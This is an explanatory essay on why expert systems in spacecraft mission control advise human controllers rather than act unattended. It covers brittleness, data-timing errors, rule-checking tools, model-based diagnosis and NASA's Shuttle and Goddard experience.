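# Why Expert Systems in Critical Space Operations Support Decisions Rather Than Run Unattended

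## Rule-based systems, advice and unattended operation

An expert system is a computer program that draws conclusions from if-then rules, which its builders write from specialists' knowledge. Since the 1980s, engineers have used these programs to help run spacecraft by checking measurements sent from orbit, suggesting what may have broken and recommending a response. Newer kinds of AI, including language models, now do some of the same work. But where a mistake could lead to the loss of a spacecraft or crew, a person usually still decides what to do, an arrangement called decision support. In unattended operation, the software acts without prior approval and without anyone watching who could intervene in time.

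Those who argue that expert systems should support decisions rather than run unattended usually give two reasons. The first is that the systems are brittle, meaning that their performance drops sharply, often without warning, on cases their builders did not anticipate. The second is that engineers have rarely demonstrated that the systems stay reliable without supervision. To judge these reasons, readers need to know roughly how the programs work, whom they advise, and what spacecraft already do on their own.

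### Rules, facts and an inference engine

An expert system stores its if-then rules separately from the facts of the current case. General-purpose code called the inference engine finds a rule whose conditions all match the facts, adds that rule's conclusion to the facts, and repeats the process until no further rule applies.

A Space Shuttle landing rule from May 1988, which appears in the National Academies' *Proposed Weather Factors Governing Launch Commit Criteria and Flight Rules*, makes a convenient example. The Shuttle had three auxiliary power units, which drove the hydraulics for its steering surfaces and brakes. In daylight it could normally land in a crosswind of up to 12 knots. With one unit failed, the limit fell to 10. For a program, that becomes:

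- IF one auxiliary power unit has failed, THEN the crosswind limit is 10 knots.
- IF the peak crosswind is above the limit, THEN the landing site is no-go.

Suppose unit 2 has failed and the forecast crosswind is 11 knots. The engine applies the first rule and gets a limit of 10 knots, then applies the second and reports a no-go. With all three units running, the same wind would be acceptable. The program can also print the rules it used, so a specialist can check every step.

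NASA wrote this rule for people and explained underneath that one more failure would leave the Shuttle with weakened steering and braking at touchdown. The two-line version omits that explanation. An engineer who knows the reason can work out what to do about another fault that weakens the brakes, while an inference engine can only match the rule's conditions. The launch rules of the same period also had a "good sense rule" for hazards that no other rule listed. It required the weather officer to report any such threat and allowed the launch director to stop the countdown. A rule that open gives an inference engine no specific condition to match.

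### Who runs a spacecraft

A spacecraft sends measurements of its own state, called telemetry, to the ground and receives commands back. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS 18890* (2024), which adopts an international standard, defines spacecraft operation, including recovery from onboard problems, as an activity at a mission control centre.

Flight controllers do this work. *Artificial Intelligence* (Frank, 2019), an account of NASA's autonomy projects, divides it into monitoring (determining the spacecraft's state), planning (deciding what it should do and when), execution (sending commands and confirming their results) and fault management (detecting faults, identifying them and working out their consequences). Each controller looks after one area, such as electrical power or the spacecraft's orientation.

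A flight director leads the controllers and makes the final decisions. On NASA missions other than those to the International Space Station, the US Code of Federal Regulations (*Chain of command*) requires even the astronaut in command to answer to the flight director, except in emergencies. In the Apollo years, managers could overrule a flight director during a mission only by firing him, according to Discover's *How To Be a NASA Mission Controller*.

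Flight teams make many of their decisions before launch through flight rules, which are agreements about what the team will do if a given condition occurs. Keyser (1974), in *Apollo Experience Report*, describes how one such rule was developed. Planners of the first Moon landing found that, for some landing sites, Earth would lose the lander's telemetry and tracking between 50,000 and 20,000 feet. Flight controllers wanted unbroken data, but the crew thought voice contact would be enough. Simulations then showed that controllers could manage without constant telemetry if they had adequate data at each point where they had to decide whether to continue the descent. The final rule called for an abort if telemetry was lost early in the powered descent, but for continuing if it was lost a few minutes later, after a point called low gate.

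Flight rules are already in if-then form, which helps explain why mission control seemed well suited to expert systems. They also give a rough measure of how well problems can be anticipated. Keyser reports that about 80 percent of the problems in Apollo flights, large and small, had a response documented before launch. Controllers solved the other 20 percent in flight with the same style of reasoning. Keyser considered solving problems in flight less desirable because it left little or no time to test the answer in simulation.

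### From display to acting alone

There are many intermediate arrangements between a screen that shows numbers and a computer that runs everything. The best-known scale of them comes from Sheridan and Verplank, and *Past, present and future implications of human supervisory control in space missions* (Sim, Cummings and Smith, 2008) applies it to spaceflight. NASA's *New Book Offers Inside Look at Station Flight Controllers* describes a real alarm on 14 January 2015, when a display in Houston indicated that toxic ammonia was leaking from a cooling loop into the International Space Station. The right-hand column below gives a hypothetical station response to that alarm at each of the ten levels. Only the response at level 7 resembles what the software did.

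| Level | What the computer does | The ammonia alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Controllers read the raw measurements and work out a response |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen lists every response, from sealing the modules to waiting for another reading |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | The screen shows only "seal" and "wait" |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends sealing the modules |
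| 5 | Acts if a person approves | A controller presses a key and the vents close |
| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes in time | The vents close after 30 seconds unless a controller cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs people | The vents close at once and an alarm sounds |
| 8 | Acts, and informs people only if asked | The vents close, and controllers learn why only by querying the computer |
| 9 | Acts, and informs people only if its own criteria call for it | The vents close, perhaps with no message |
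| 10 | Acts alone and ignores people | The vents stay closed whatever controllers command |

That night the software immediately stopped the fans and closed the vents between modules. The crew followed a memorised procedure, moved to the Russian segment, which has no ammonia systems, and tested the air. Controllers meanwhile looked for other signs of a real leak and found none. They started a pump as a further check, then concluded that a computer problem had produced false readings. The crew went back in after nine hours.

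So one event involved several levels of automation. The vents closed automatically, and closing them on a false alarm would have done little harm because people could undo it. The software played no part in declaring the alarm false, where an error could have sent six people back into poisoned air. It is more useful to ask how automated a particular decision is than how automated a spacecraft is as a whole.

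Space agencies also have scales of their own. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025) is the current standard of a body that brings together the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations. It applies to spacecraft without crews, and it grades the autonomy of their routine operations:

- E1: people on the ground control the spacecraft in real time, and it stores only a few commands for safety.
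- E2: the spacecraft carries out a schedule that the ground has planned and loaded in advance.
- E3: the spacecraft adapts, starting stored procedures when particular events occur.
- E4: the ground sets goals, and the spacecraft replans its own activities to meet them.

An Earth-observation satellite at E2 would take a picture at its scheduled time. At E3 it might skip the picture because its camera was too hot, and at E4 it could rearrange the day's pictures to fit in the one it missed. ECSS does not rank E4 above the other levels. Each mission weighs the risks and costs and chooses a level that suits its ground-station coverage and the length of outage it can accept.

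### Unapproved, unwatched and out of reach

Sheridan and Verplank's scale describes a person's part in each action, while the European scale describes what a spacecraft can do between instructions. A satellite at E2 may run for days with nobody watching it, even though people have approved every command it carries out. "Acting alone" can therefore mean running unwatched or acting without human approval, and arguments about autonomy often confuse the two.

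The station's software closed the vents without approval, but NASA's Mission Control in Houston was staffed at the time, as it is around the clock while people are in space. If the software had done something harmful, a controller could have tried to override it immediately.

Most robotic spacecraft have no one available to act on advice for much of the time. According to ECSS, deep-space missions typically have to continue normal operations for 10 days without ground contact, plus the length of any conjunction, when the Sun lies close to the line between the spacecraft and Earth and disrupts the radio link. Frank reported in 2019 that NASA planned for Gateway, a small station near the Moon, to operate independently for up to 21 days with no crew aboard.

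Signal delay is a separate problem, because even a controller who is always at the console can respond too late. A radio signal could take about 20 minutes each way between Earth and a crewed ship bound for Mars, and Watson, Johnson and Trevino, in *System Engineering of Autonomous Space Vehicles*, put the resulting response time at 41 minutes. They argue that the ship must handle urgent problems itself from a distance of only 2 light-minutes, where a reply from Earth already takes 5 minutes. Voyager 1 is an extreme case. It passed one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026, according to EarthSky's *Voyager 1 reaches 1 light-day from Earth!* (2026), so its controllers wait two days to see the effect of a command.

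How much the delay matters depends on how fast the trouble develops. Controllers on Earth can help with a pump that is wearing out over a month, even at Voyager's distance, but not with a thruster that sticks open during a landing on Mars. A ship out of Earth's reach may still have an astronaut on board watching it. Operation counts as unattended here only if nobody approves the system's actions beforehand and nobody anywhere could intervene before the damage is done.

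### What spacecraft have always done alone

Even in this strict sense, unattended operation is long-established and common. Fault protection is onboard software that detects predefined faults and responds with fixed actions. If it cannot deal with a serious fault, it puts the spacecraft into safe mode, a minimal state that preserves power and communication while the spacecraft waits for instructions.

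ECSS sets out in detail what this software may do. A fault monitor must not react to a single reading. Each response must leave the spacecraft in a predictable configuration. Onboard software passes any failure it cannot handle to the next level up, and the highest level is the ground. Controllers must be able to switch each autonomous function on or off. The spacecraft enters safe mode automatically but recovers under ground control.

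Engineers trust software to put a spacecraft into safe mode more readily than to bring it out. Entering safe mode requires almost no diagnosis, because the same response suits a failed sensor, a corrupted memory or a fault that nobody has ever seen, and a false alarm usually means some lost observing time. Before the spacecraft leaves safe mode, somebody has to establish what went wrong, whether it will recur and which equipment is still fit to use. However, the previous edition of the standard, ECSS (2008), named two levels of fault management, F1 for reaching a safe state and F2 for resuming normal operations without help. The 2025 revision drops the table of these levels but still provides for onboard recovery in some cases. Those recoveries are responses to failures that the designers anticipated.

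The dispute over letting software act alone is only about diagnosis and choice in situations that nobody listed in advance. The Mars rover Spirit faced such a situation early in its mission, when it fell silent for three days and controllers then found that it was rebooting itself hundreds of times a day. They started it without its flash memory, found the error there and later repaired it. When one of Spirit's wheels began to draw too much current, engineers experimented with a test rover in imitation Martian sand and found that they could steer it in reverse. Sim and colleagues count seven failures that would have ended or severely limited the rovers' mission without people to solve them. That count is a judgement, since no other system had a chance to try, but neither of the Spirit fixes looks like the result of applying a stored rule.

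### Five possible explanations

Brittleness would account for this pattern. If rules fail mainly on cases that the people who wrote them did not foresee, operators should keep those cases and hand over the rest. Undemonstrated reliability is a different explanation, since a system might cope well with surprises and a careful operator would still refuse to leave it unattended until somebody had shown that it could. Watson and colleagues write that data on fully autonomous spacecraft operations are limited and that experiments have had mixed results. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, still lists verification and validation, the work of checking that software meets its specification and does what the mission needs, among the field's open problems. Wang also argues that many planned missions are outgrowing continuous human oversight, so the pressure to establish whether these systems are reliable is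 increasing.

Three other explanations could account for much the same behaviour. One is cost, which can favour either ground control or unattended operation. Frank says that running missions from the ground has allowed smaller crews, simpler and lighter vehicles, and lower costs. But ground control also requires many staff. Sim and colleagues report that a Shuttle mission took more than 150 people in Mission Control alone. If cost is the deciding factor, unattended operation should spread first where staff are expensive relative to the spacecraft, such as in large fleets, whether or not anyone has proved the software reliable.

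Another possible explanation is responsibility. According to NASA's job notice for flight directors, their decisions can affect human lives and assets worth billions of dollars. An agency may want a person to answer for such decisions, in which case people would keep the final say even if the software had a better record than theirs.

Habit may also play a part. The Shuttle had an automatic landing system that NASA never tested in flight. Pilots felt that using it would reduce their awareness and control, and Sim and colleagues also suspect a cultural resistance to automation. They compare two American drones with similar missions. The Army let its Shadow land automatically, while the Air Force insisted that pilots land the Predator, which could also have landed itself. The Shuttle case is hard to assign to one explanation, because NASA also judged a test too risky with so few orbiters, and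 without flight tests the system could not build a track record. The drone comparison is cleaner, but without accident rates for both fleets it cannot show that the Air Force was wrong to keep its pilots.

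## How rules fail outside the cases they were written for

Computer scientists complained of brittleness before expert systems reached Shuttle mission control. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, described programs as brittle if they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually give no sign when a case lies outside it. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, named brittleness and the amount of labour required as the two major obstacles to building large software.

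McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a program that questioned physicians about a patient and recommended antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. In its intended use, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease. But if a user told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended only two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were up because nobody had treated the diarrhoea.

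No rule in MYCIN was wrong in this case, and adding another would not have been a simple fix. The rules could refer to bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not to illness or death, so nobody could have written a rule comparing the length of a treatment with the time the patient had left.

Medicine came to understand the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, so a physician who typed in their name got the reply "unrecognized response". The physician can see this gap in the program's knowledge and look elsewhere, whereas the cholera answer looks just like a good answer. When a questioner raised the patient's safety after the lecture, McCarthy, in *Common Sense Reasoning*, replied that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense, and that it was not clear whether MYCIN needed any of its own. That fairly describes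 decision support, which depends on a physician reading the recommendation before the patient gets the drug.

### Reasons left out of the rule

The Shuttle's crosswind limit lost its explanation when it became a two-line rule. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, found that explanations were missing throughout MYCIN when he tried to use its rules to teach medical students. One rule excluded tetracycline for any patient under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule contained only the age. A physician who knows about the teeth could decide to give the drug to a dying child if nothing else would work, while MYCIN could only apply the rule.

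Specialists may struggle to explain their rules, which makes it hard to solve this problem by writing down their reasons too. Clancey reports that physicians often could not explain why a rule they followed was correct, or took a long time to offer a tentative answer. The steps behind a rule are generally the same from one patient to the next, so physicians don't need to think them through each time. This also makes the assumption behind a rule hard to find until a case violates it.

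Logicians have partly addressed this problem by writing rules that hold unless something is known to prevent them. In McCarthy's example, birds can fly, except for penguins, ostriches and birds with certain feathers removed. A method called circumscription lets a program assume that the listed exceptions are the only ones, and lets its builders add more later without rewriting the original rule. This makes a rule base much easier to correct, but the program will still assume that a bird can fly when the reason it can't isn't on the list.

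### A normal firing that looks like two faults

Hidden assumptions can be about the data as well as the subject. NASA's Real Time Data System, which brought expert systems to the Shuttle's flight controllers after the Challenger accident, included a check on the small jets that turned the spacecraft. It compared the command sent to a jet with the pressure in the jet's combustion chamber:

- IF the command is on AND the chamber pressure is low, THEN the jet has failed off (it is not firing when it should).
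- IF the command is off AND the chamber pressure is high, THEN the jet has failed on (it is firing when it should not).

Both rules are correct, provided that the two readings describe the same moment. The Shuttle sent down a full set of measurements once a second. Suppose that a healthy jet is idle in second 1 and fires normally in second 2. The diagnosis then depends on which second each reading comes from:

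| Command reading | Pressure reading | Program's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Second 1: off | Second 1: low | No fault |
| Second 2: on | Second 2: high | No fault |
| Second 2: on | Second 1: low | Failed off |
| Second 1: off | Second 2: high | Failed on |

So the same normal firing can produce either of two opposite diagnoses. A controller who saw "failed on" flash for a second would probably wait for the next reading, but a program with authority to isolate a jet might shut down a healthy one.

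This was a realistic danger at the time, because at least one major NASA system and two new commercial products kept the latest value of each measurement in a single table, whatever second it came from. A program that read several values from such a table would almost certainly get values from different seconds.

### What the repairs can hide

As their main repair, the engineers kept each second's measurements together in one block of memory, called a buffer, and released it to the expert systems only when it was complete. They rotated through four buffers so that a slow program could finish reading one before new data overwrote it. Releasing only complete buffers removes the two false diagnoses in the table, but a smaller timing gap remains because the Shuttle spread each second's measurements over 100 short frames. If the command reading came early in the second and the pressure reading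 late, a jet that started firing in between could still look as if it had failed on.

Radio noise also caused trouble. The ground software scored the quality of each second of data from 0 to 100 by counting how many of its 100 frames had arrived in order. Many displays showed the data whatever its score, but critical automated checks discarded anything below 100. Noise was usually brief, so the program would normally lose a second or so of data. A fault that swung the antenna away from Earth would be harder to handle because the fault itself would make the link worse. The program would discard data that a controller could still see on a noisy screen and try to interpret.

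The software also marked each measurement as valid or invalid. The Shuttle sent only about half of its roughly 32,000 measurements to the ground at any one time, and it sent engine data, for instance, only when needed for launch. When a new value failed to arrive, the software kept the old one with a warning mark, so that a program would not treat an old engine pressure as current.

The engineers used a filter for readings with only two values, such as the position of a switch, that passed a change to the expert system only after it had lasted a set number of seconds. Suppose the setting is three seconds and a faulty valve sensor flips between open and closed every second. No reading lasts long enough to pass, so the expert system keeps receiving the last steady value and the valve appears to be fine. The engineers knew about this limitation and found that the filter worked well for their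 purposes.

Different measurements had different filter settings, which could bring back the original problem. If a change in the command passes its filter after one second and a change in the pressure only after three, a normal firing looks for two seconds like a jet that has failed off. The engineers could not keep filtered values aligned in time. They stored these values separately from the buffers and considered them suitable for slowly changing quantities.

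Fast-changing numbers went through a range check, which threw out values that were not physically reasonable. This check could also throw out an extreme reading that was true. The Shuttle's propellant tanks were normally at about 245 pounds per square inch (psi) and set off an alarm above 300. If an engineer had set the upper limit of the range at 350, the program would have thrown out a true reading of 400.

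The filters were still necessary, because without them the expert systems would have raised false alarms constantly. *Organization of Expert Systems Tutorial* (1982) had already warned that unreliable data lead to unreliable interpretations, and that a program must be able to determine which readings are reliable. But whoever sets a filter decides in advance what counts as noise, so the filter may remove evidence of a fault that nobody has seen before.

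### Sound procedures in the wrong order

Rules that are each correct can also give wrong results when applied together. Georgeff and Ingrand's *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning* describes a program for handling faults in the same Shuttle jets, which they tested on a simulator built for the purpose. Instead of single rules, the program stored short procedures, many of them from the Shuttle's malfunction manuals, and could work on several at once.

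In one test, a propellant tank was at its normal 245 psi, but one of its two pressure sensors had stuck at 170 psi. The low reading set off an alarm. One part of the program requested the tank's pressure to check whether the alarm was genuine. Meanwhile, another part detected that the sensors disagreed and started a procedure to find the broken one.

If the program answered the request first, it would average the two sensors and report an incorrect pressure of 207 psi. If it dealt with the faulty sensor first, it would discard that reading, report 245 psi and correctly dismiss the alarm. Georgeff and Ingrand solved this by labelling certain procedures as safety handlers and always running them before anything else.

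That is a good repair for a conflict somebody has noticed, but the way the program picked the broken sensor is a harder problem. If one reading was outside the normal limits, the program assumed that reading was wrong, as astronauts and controllers also did. Suppose the tank really is leaking and has fallen to 170 psi, while the other sensor has stuck at 245. The program receives the same two numbers it would if the tank were sound and the low sensor had failed, so it discards the healthy sensor and dismisses a true alarm.

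The two readings don't distinguish these two cases, so reordering the procedures wouldn't either. The program had procedures for checking sensors elsewhere in the pipework, but it used them only when a tank had no second sensor to compare. A controller who followed the manual would make the same mistake at first, but might become suspicious on seeing propellant disappear.

Two automatic systems can also interfere with each other. When a pressure regulator failed and the pressure in a tank rose above 300 psi, the procedure was to switch to a backup regulator and then return its valve to the control of the Shuttle's computers. If the crew returned the valve while the pressure was still above 300 psi, the computers would shut it again, so the malfunction manual included an instruction to wait.

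### Slower when something breaks

The time an inference engine needs depends on what is happening to the spacecraft, because each conclusion may set off further rules. The expert system that monitored the Shuttle's communications had about 500 rules. Its builders found that about 100 held the key logic for detecting a fault, and set the rest to run only when one of those 100 found something.

The computer could run the 100 rules two or three times a second, so all 500 would take about two seconds. This fits the engineers' measurements. Much of the processing met the target of once a second, and all of it finished within a cycle of two to three seconds. Controllers watching the displays did not notice any delay.

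The program was therefore slowest when something had broken. Its builders accepted this because they reasoned that a system still serves its purpose if it slows down during a failure but delivers its expertise. That seems right for a program that only advises, since the controller needs more than two seconds to read the advice. The builders contrasted their program with an aircraft's flight control system, where a late answer can mean loss of control. If the program had been responsible for shutting off a stuck jet, its slowest possible response would have mattered much more than its average speed.

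Georgeff and Ingrand designed their program with this in mind and could guarantee that it would notice any new event within a fixed time. But guaranteeing a time for the whole response to a leak requires analyzing every procedure that might run before the response is complete. Engineers would still need to work out the longest chain of rules that a fault could set off, even with modern processors that would finish 500 rules almost instantly.

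### Searching for the missing rule

Software can find some gaps in a set of rules. In *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe describe a checker for ONCOCIN, a program that advised physicians at a Stanford cancer clinic. The checker gathers all the rules that set a particular drug dose, lists every combination of their conditions, and looks for combinations with no rule or with rules that disagree.

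In one example, the dose depended on three conditions: whether the patient's blood counts called for a reduction, whether this was the first cycle of treatment, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. These conditions gave eight possible combinations. After someone had added one rule and deleted another, the checker found two combinations with no rule and one where two rules gave different doses. During ONCOCIN's development, the checker also found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) describes the use of a similar program, CHECK, on a wide variety of other rule bases.

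Checkers like these are worth having, especially since Suwa and colleagues say that even hundreds of test cases can rarely guarantee that a rule base is free of errors. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and twenty yes-or-no conditions that all bear on one decision would give more than a million. Many would be meaningless, such as "male and pregnant", and a specialist has to identify them.

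The bigger limitation is that the checker builds its list from conditions already in the rules. For the two thruster rules, it would list four combinations of command and pressure. Two have a rule, and an engineer would confirm that the other two are normal and need none. The checker would then pass the rule base as complete and consistent, but the rule base would still misdiagnose a normal firing because neither rule has a condition for when the readings were taken.

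### Would more rules cure it?

The usual reply is that a brittle system is an unfinished one. The best early evidence for that view is XCON, a program that Digital Equipment Corporation used to check computer orders and work out how the parts fitted together. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, write that the company nearly cancelled it three times because the prototype kept making mistakes. XCON grew from about 700 rules to about 3,500, and eventually handled more than 97 percent of orders for the VAX-11, the type of computer it was first built for.

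Adding rules can work very well, but XCON had advantages that few spacecraft programs have. Orders kept arriving, staff reported the errors, a specific person was responsible for correcting each kind, and a wrong order meant only a delay while the customer waited for parts. Bobrow and colleagues point out that test cases are hard to collect for a problem that comes up once every six months, and may have little in common anyway. They conclude that expert systems suit work that is "fairly routine and mundane, not exotic and rare", which almost by definition excludes spacecraft emergencies.

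Rule bases also have to grow because the work they cover changes. Of the roughly 2,500 rules added to XCON, somewhat less than 40 percent made major improvements to its existing knowledge and another 10 percent made minor ones. The rest extended the program to new types of computer and new tasks, such as laying out cables. A spacecraft also changes as its parts age and its controllers find new uses for it, so a rule base that was complete at launch would later have gaps.

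Lenat and colleagues wanted to go much further. They argued that people cope with surprises by falling back on more general knowledge and by using analogies. A doctor with no specific treatment left, for example, might think of the disease as an enemy and try to contain it. Through their project, Cyc, they set out to write down enough everyday knowledge for a program to do the same. Lenat (1995) later recalled starting the work "knowing we had little chance of success", but seeing no alternative. Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, described 35 years of work and tens of millions of rules in *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021). Those figures measure effort, and only a test on faults that nobody had anticipated could show a spacecraft operator how Cyc would perform on them.

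A more modest approach is to teach a program about the cases just beyond its boundary. Clancey (1986) describes NEOMYCIN, a successor to MYCIN that included diseases a physician might confuse with meningitis, so that the program could conclude that a patient had something else. The new set of diseases also has a boundary, but a designer can place it so that the cases left outside are rare or harmless.

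Adding detail to a rule can even make a program less robust. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey revisits NEOMYCIN's general advice to ask broad questions before narrow ones. A programmer could replace this advice with the exact circumstances in which it helps, for instance when the physician is in a hurry and the symptom is rare. The program would then need to know whether those conditions held, and it would stop following the advice in other situations where it might have been useful. The Shuttle launch team's "good sense rule" would lose its value in the same way if someone replaced it with a list of hazards.

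### Reasoning from a model of the machine

Another reply is that rules linking symptoms to faults are the wrong kind of knowledge. In model-based diagnosis, engineers instead describe how each component behaves when it works and how the components are connected. The program uses this description to predict what the sensors should read. When the readings differ from the prediction, it looks for component failures that would explain the difference. Bobrow and colleagues describe an early example, Sophie, which could reason from first principles about how a device worked and suggest which parts might be broken.

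The leaking tank shows why this is attractive. A program using a model would consider two explanations for readings of 170 and 245 psi: either the low sensor is broken, or the tank is leaking and the high sensor is stuck. It could then work out that only a leak would affect the helium supply. High-pressure helium pushes the propellant out of the tank, so if the tank is leaking, more helium should flow in and the supply pressure should fall. Nobody needs to have written a rule for this pair of faults, as long as the model includes the helium supply.

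In 1986 Bobrow and colleagues judged such systems too slow for most large practical problems and said they were used only for research. Computers are now fast enough that speed is no longer a strong general objection, although a large model can still produce very many combinations of faults to consider.

A more lasting difficulty is that the model is also incomplete. Suppose leaking propellant freezes a nearby cable and an unrelated instrument stops working. If the model doesn't link the fuel line to the cable, the program will diagnose two separate failures, and it may recommend switching to a backup instrument that uses the same cable. Mistimed data can cause errors with a model as easily as with a rule. If the program receives a command from one second and a pressure reading from the next, it will look for a broken component that would explain them, and will probably diagnose a failure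 even if nothing is broken.

Unlike MYCIN, a model-based diagnosis program can report that none of the faults in its model explains the readings, and a designer can have the system call for help or enter safe mode when that happens. This catches surprises that contradict the model, but not the frozen cable, because two ordinary failures explain those readings. On this analysis, model-based diagnosis reduces brittleness more than any other remedy considered here, though the operator still has to know what the engineers left out.

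### Detectors that learn from telemetry

Many newer systems have no handwritten rules or model. In a common design, engineers train a program on months or years of telemetry, mostly from normal operation, until it can predict each reading from the ones before it. The program then raises an alarm when a reading is too far from its prediction. Because nobody has to list the faults, it can detect a failure that no engineer has described, the kind that rules handle worst.

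A detector trained on past data is weak when the data is unfamiliar. Suppose a battery stayed between 5 and 20°C throughout the training period. Controllers then turn the spacecraft to observe a new target, sunlight falls on the battery, and it settles harmlessly at 26°C. A detector trained without data from this orientation may report an anomaly every time. If the engineers widen the alarm threshold to stop the false alarms, they may miss a battery that reaches 26°C in the old orientation because it is failing. They could instead retrain the detector on the new data, but if the battery has been slowly deteriorating in the meantime, the detector will learn to treat the deterioration as normal.

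Cycorp, which sells a rival technology, criticises machine learning for needing large amounts of data, failing to generalise from one area to another and being unable to explain its results. The last criticism is too sweeping, because a detector can at least show which measurement departed from its prediction and by how much, but this does not identify the cause. A detector that receives only battery temperatures cannot distinguish a failing battery from one in sunlight, because either could produce the number 26. A controller can check the schedule and see that the spacecraft had just turned.

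## Expert systems used in mission control and satellite ground stations

NASA's flight controllers first used expert systems during a Shuttle mission in September 1988, on STS-26, the first flight after the Challenger accident. *Space Shuttle telemetry monitoring by expert systems in mission control* (Muratore, Heindel and colleagues, 1989) describes two programs from that mission, one for the Shuttle's communications and one for its main engines. The communications program ran on the Real Time Data System, a network of workstations that NASA installed alongside the mainframe computer in Mission Control.

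Mission Control had changed little since Apollo. The mainframe showed numbers in a single colour, 250 of them on one communications display, and controllers had to interpret them. For some calculations, controllers copied figures off the screen by hand and typed them into a small personal computer.

*Real-time data acquisition at mission control* gives two reasons for the change. NASA wanted to fly more often without hiring many more controllers, and it was about to lose much of its experience. Hiring freezes between Apollo and the Shuttle had left about half of its staff within five years of retirement, while the other half were under 35 and had worked only on the Shuttle. NASA hoped to record what the veterans knew before they left. The Inertial Upper Stage, a rocket that carried satellites from the Shuttle into higher orbits, also had many controllers near retirement, and its programme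 commissioned a prototype expert system for the same reason.

Neither aim required software that made decisions. The engineers who built the Real Time Data System contrasted it with factory automation, which uses robots to do the same work for less money. NASA wanted to get more work done without spending more, and the goal in Mission Control was "to support the human operator, and not to eliminate the human".

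### What the Shuttle's controllers gained

One of the most important programs applied the crosswind rules for landing. Edwards Air Force Base in California has several runways and changeable winds. A weather officer used to read the winds aloud while the flight director checked them against a paper graph. The program received the wind reports electronically, calculated the crosswinds, applied the flight rules and displayed the result, but the flight director still chose the runway.

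Several times during flights, the workstations detected a problem before controllers noticed it on the old displays. The rules may be only part of the reason. The workstations showed telemetry three to four seconds earlier than the mainframe did, so a program could have been first even if it reasoned no faster than a person. The builders' account also gives no count of false alarms or missed faults.

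Other benefits came mainly from the way the system displayed and replayed data, rather than from its rules. Controllers of the Shuttle's robotic arm had been working out its position from a list of joint angles, and a workstation now drew the arm for them. When an engine problem stopped the first attempt to launch STS-34, engineers replayed the data within minutes. This would have taken between 30 minutes and five hours on the older equipment. The director of mission operations said that those few minutes had paid for the system's development.

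In several cases NASA removed the mainframe displays and controllers relied on the workstations alone. That is better evidence of usefulness than a developer's opinion, but a tool can be useful to a controller without being fit to run unattended. On a heavily loaded workstation, the software that collected telemetry fell behind every 10 to 12 hours, and the equipment then lost data while it reset. A controller would see a short gap in the data, but a program operating a valve by itself would have had to handle about two such gaps a day.

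### Restarting computers and recycling air

At first, a human operator also watched the workstations for programs that had stopped working, found the cause and restarted them. This was slow when several programs failed at once, and NASA did not want to pay for someone to do it around the clock.

Engineers gave each workstation a small program called an autopilot. If a service stopped doing useful work, the autopilot tried to shut it down cleanly, forced it to stop if necessary, and started a fresh copy. A rule-based expert system called PILOT sat above the autopilots and tracked the whole network. Its builders wanted it to eventually manage the network unattended, but the early version mainly gave advice.

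So the simpler program was allowed to do more on its own than the expert system. Restarting a frozen program is usually the right response and does little damage when it is wrong. PILOT's builders also wanted it to reroute data around failed workstations, but that requires a correct diagnosis, because a mistake could cut off controllers who were receiving good data. Engineers let a spacecraft enter safe mode by itself for much the same reason they let an autopilot restart a program.

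Johnson Space Center, the home of Mission Control, gave software more autonomy in ground tests of life-support equipment, which recycles a crew's air and water. The control software ran by itself most of the time. The gases in a sealed chamber usually change slowly enough for an engineer to return and correct a mistake, and on the ground people can leave the chamber if necessary. These tests are evidence that software can control such equipment for long periods without constant attention, but they are weaker evidence that this would be safe on a ship travelling to Mars, where the crew would have no other air to breathe.

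### Errors that controllers correct

In *Making intelligent systems team players*, Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues (1991) evaluated fault-management programs within NASA, concentrating on how the programs and their users worked together. A companion guide for designers, of the same title, identifies significant design problems that affected reliability and usability, some of which common design practice did not solve. Malin and colleagues recommend designing the user's part together with the program's reasoning. *Design for Interaction Between Humans and Intelligent Systems During Real-Time Fault Management* treats the user as one of the subsystems, so designers have to plan how people and software will share each task.

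Suppose a program reports that an antenna has failed, but does not show the readings behind this conclusion or let the controller record that the antenna is off for a test. The program adds to the controller's work instead of reducing it, because the controller has to repeat the diagnosis to decide whether to believe the alarm, and then ignore the alarm until the test is over.

*How to make automated systems team players* (2002) makes the broader claim that many teams of people and machines perform adequately only because the people are resourceful enough to make up for the machines' shortcomings. When such a team fails, though, people have traditionally blamed human error.

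If that is right, a good record in Mission Control reflects the work of the controller and the program together. A controller who recognizes a false alarm may ignore it, and the program's mistake will not show in the outcome of the mission. Measuring the program's own error rate would require recording every conclusion it reached and comparing each one with the spacecraft's actual condition, as later established. Developers wrote most of the published accounts of these systems, and they mainly describe what their programs achieved. These accounts are good evidence that controllers adopted the programs and found them useful, but not of how often the programs would have done harm if run unattended.

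### Advice for the COBE satellite

NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, which operates science satellites, also began with advice. Dutilly, in *Automation of Spacecraft Control Centers*, distinguished three kinds of expert system by their authority:

- A passive system only recommends actions to the analyst, which was Goddard's name for a flight controller.
- An active system can also carry out a correction when the analyst tells it to.
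- An autonomous system finds and corrects problems independently, and reports what it has done.

Dutilly wrote that the first systems in a control centre had to be passive, partly so that a person could correct any false conclusion. An autonomous system would have to be proved safe for the spacecraft and accepted by the people who operated it. Unproven reliability was therefore an explicit reason for keeping people in charge at Goddard, but a good safety record alone might not have persuaded staff to accept an autonomous system.

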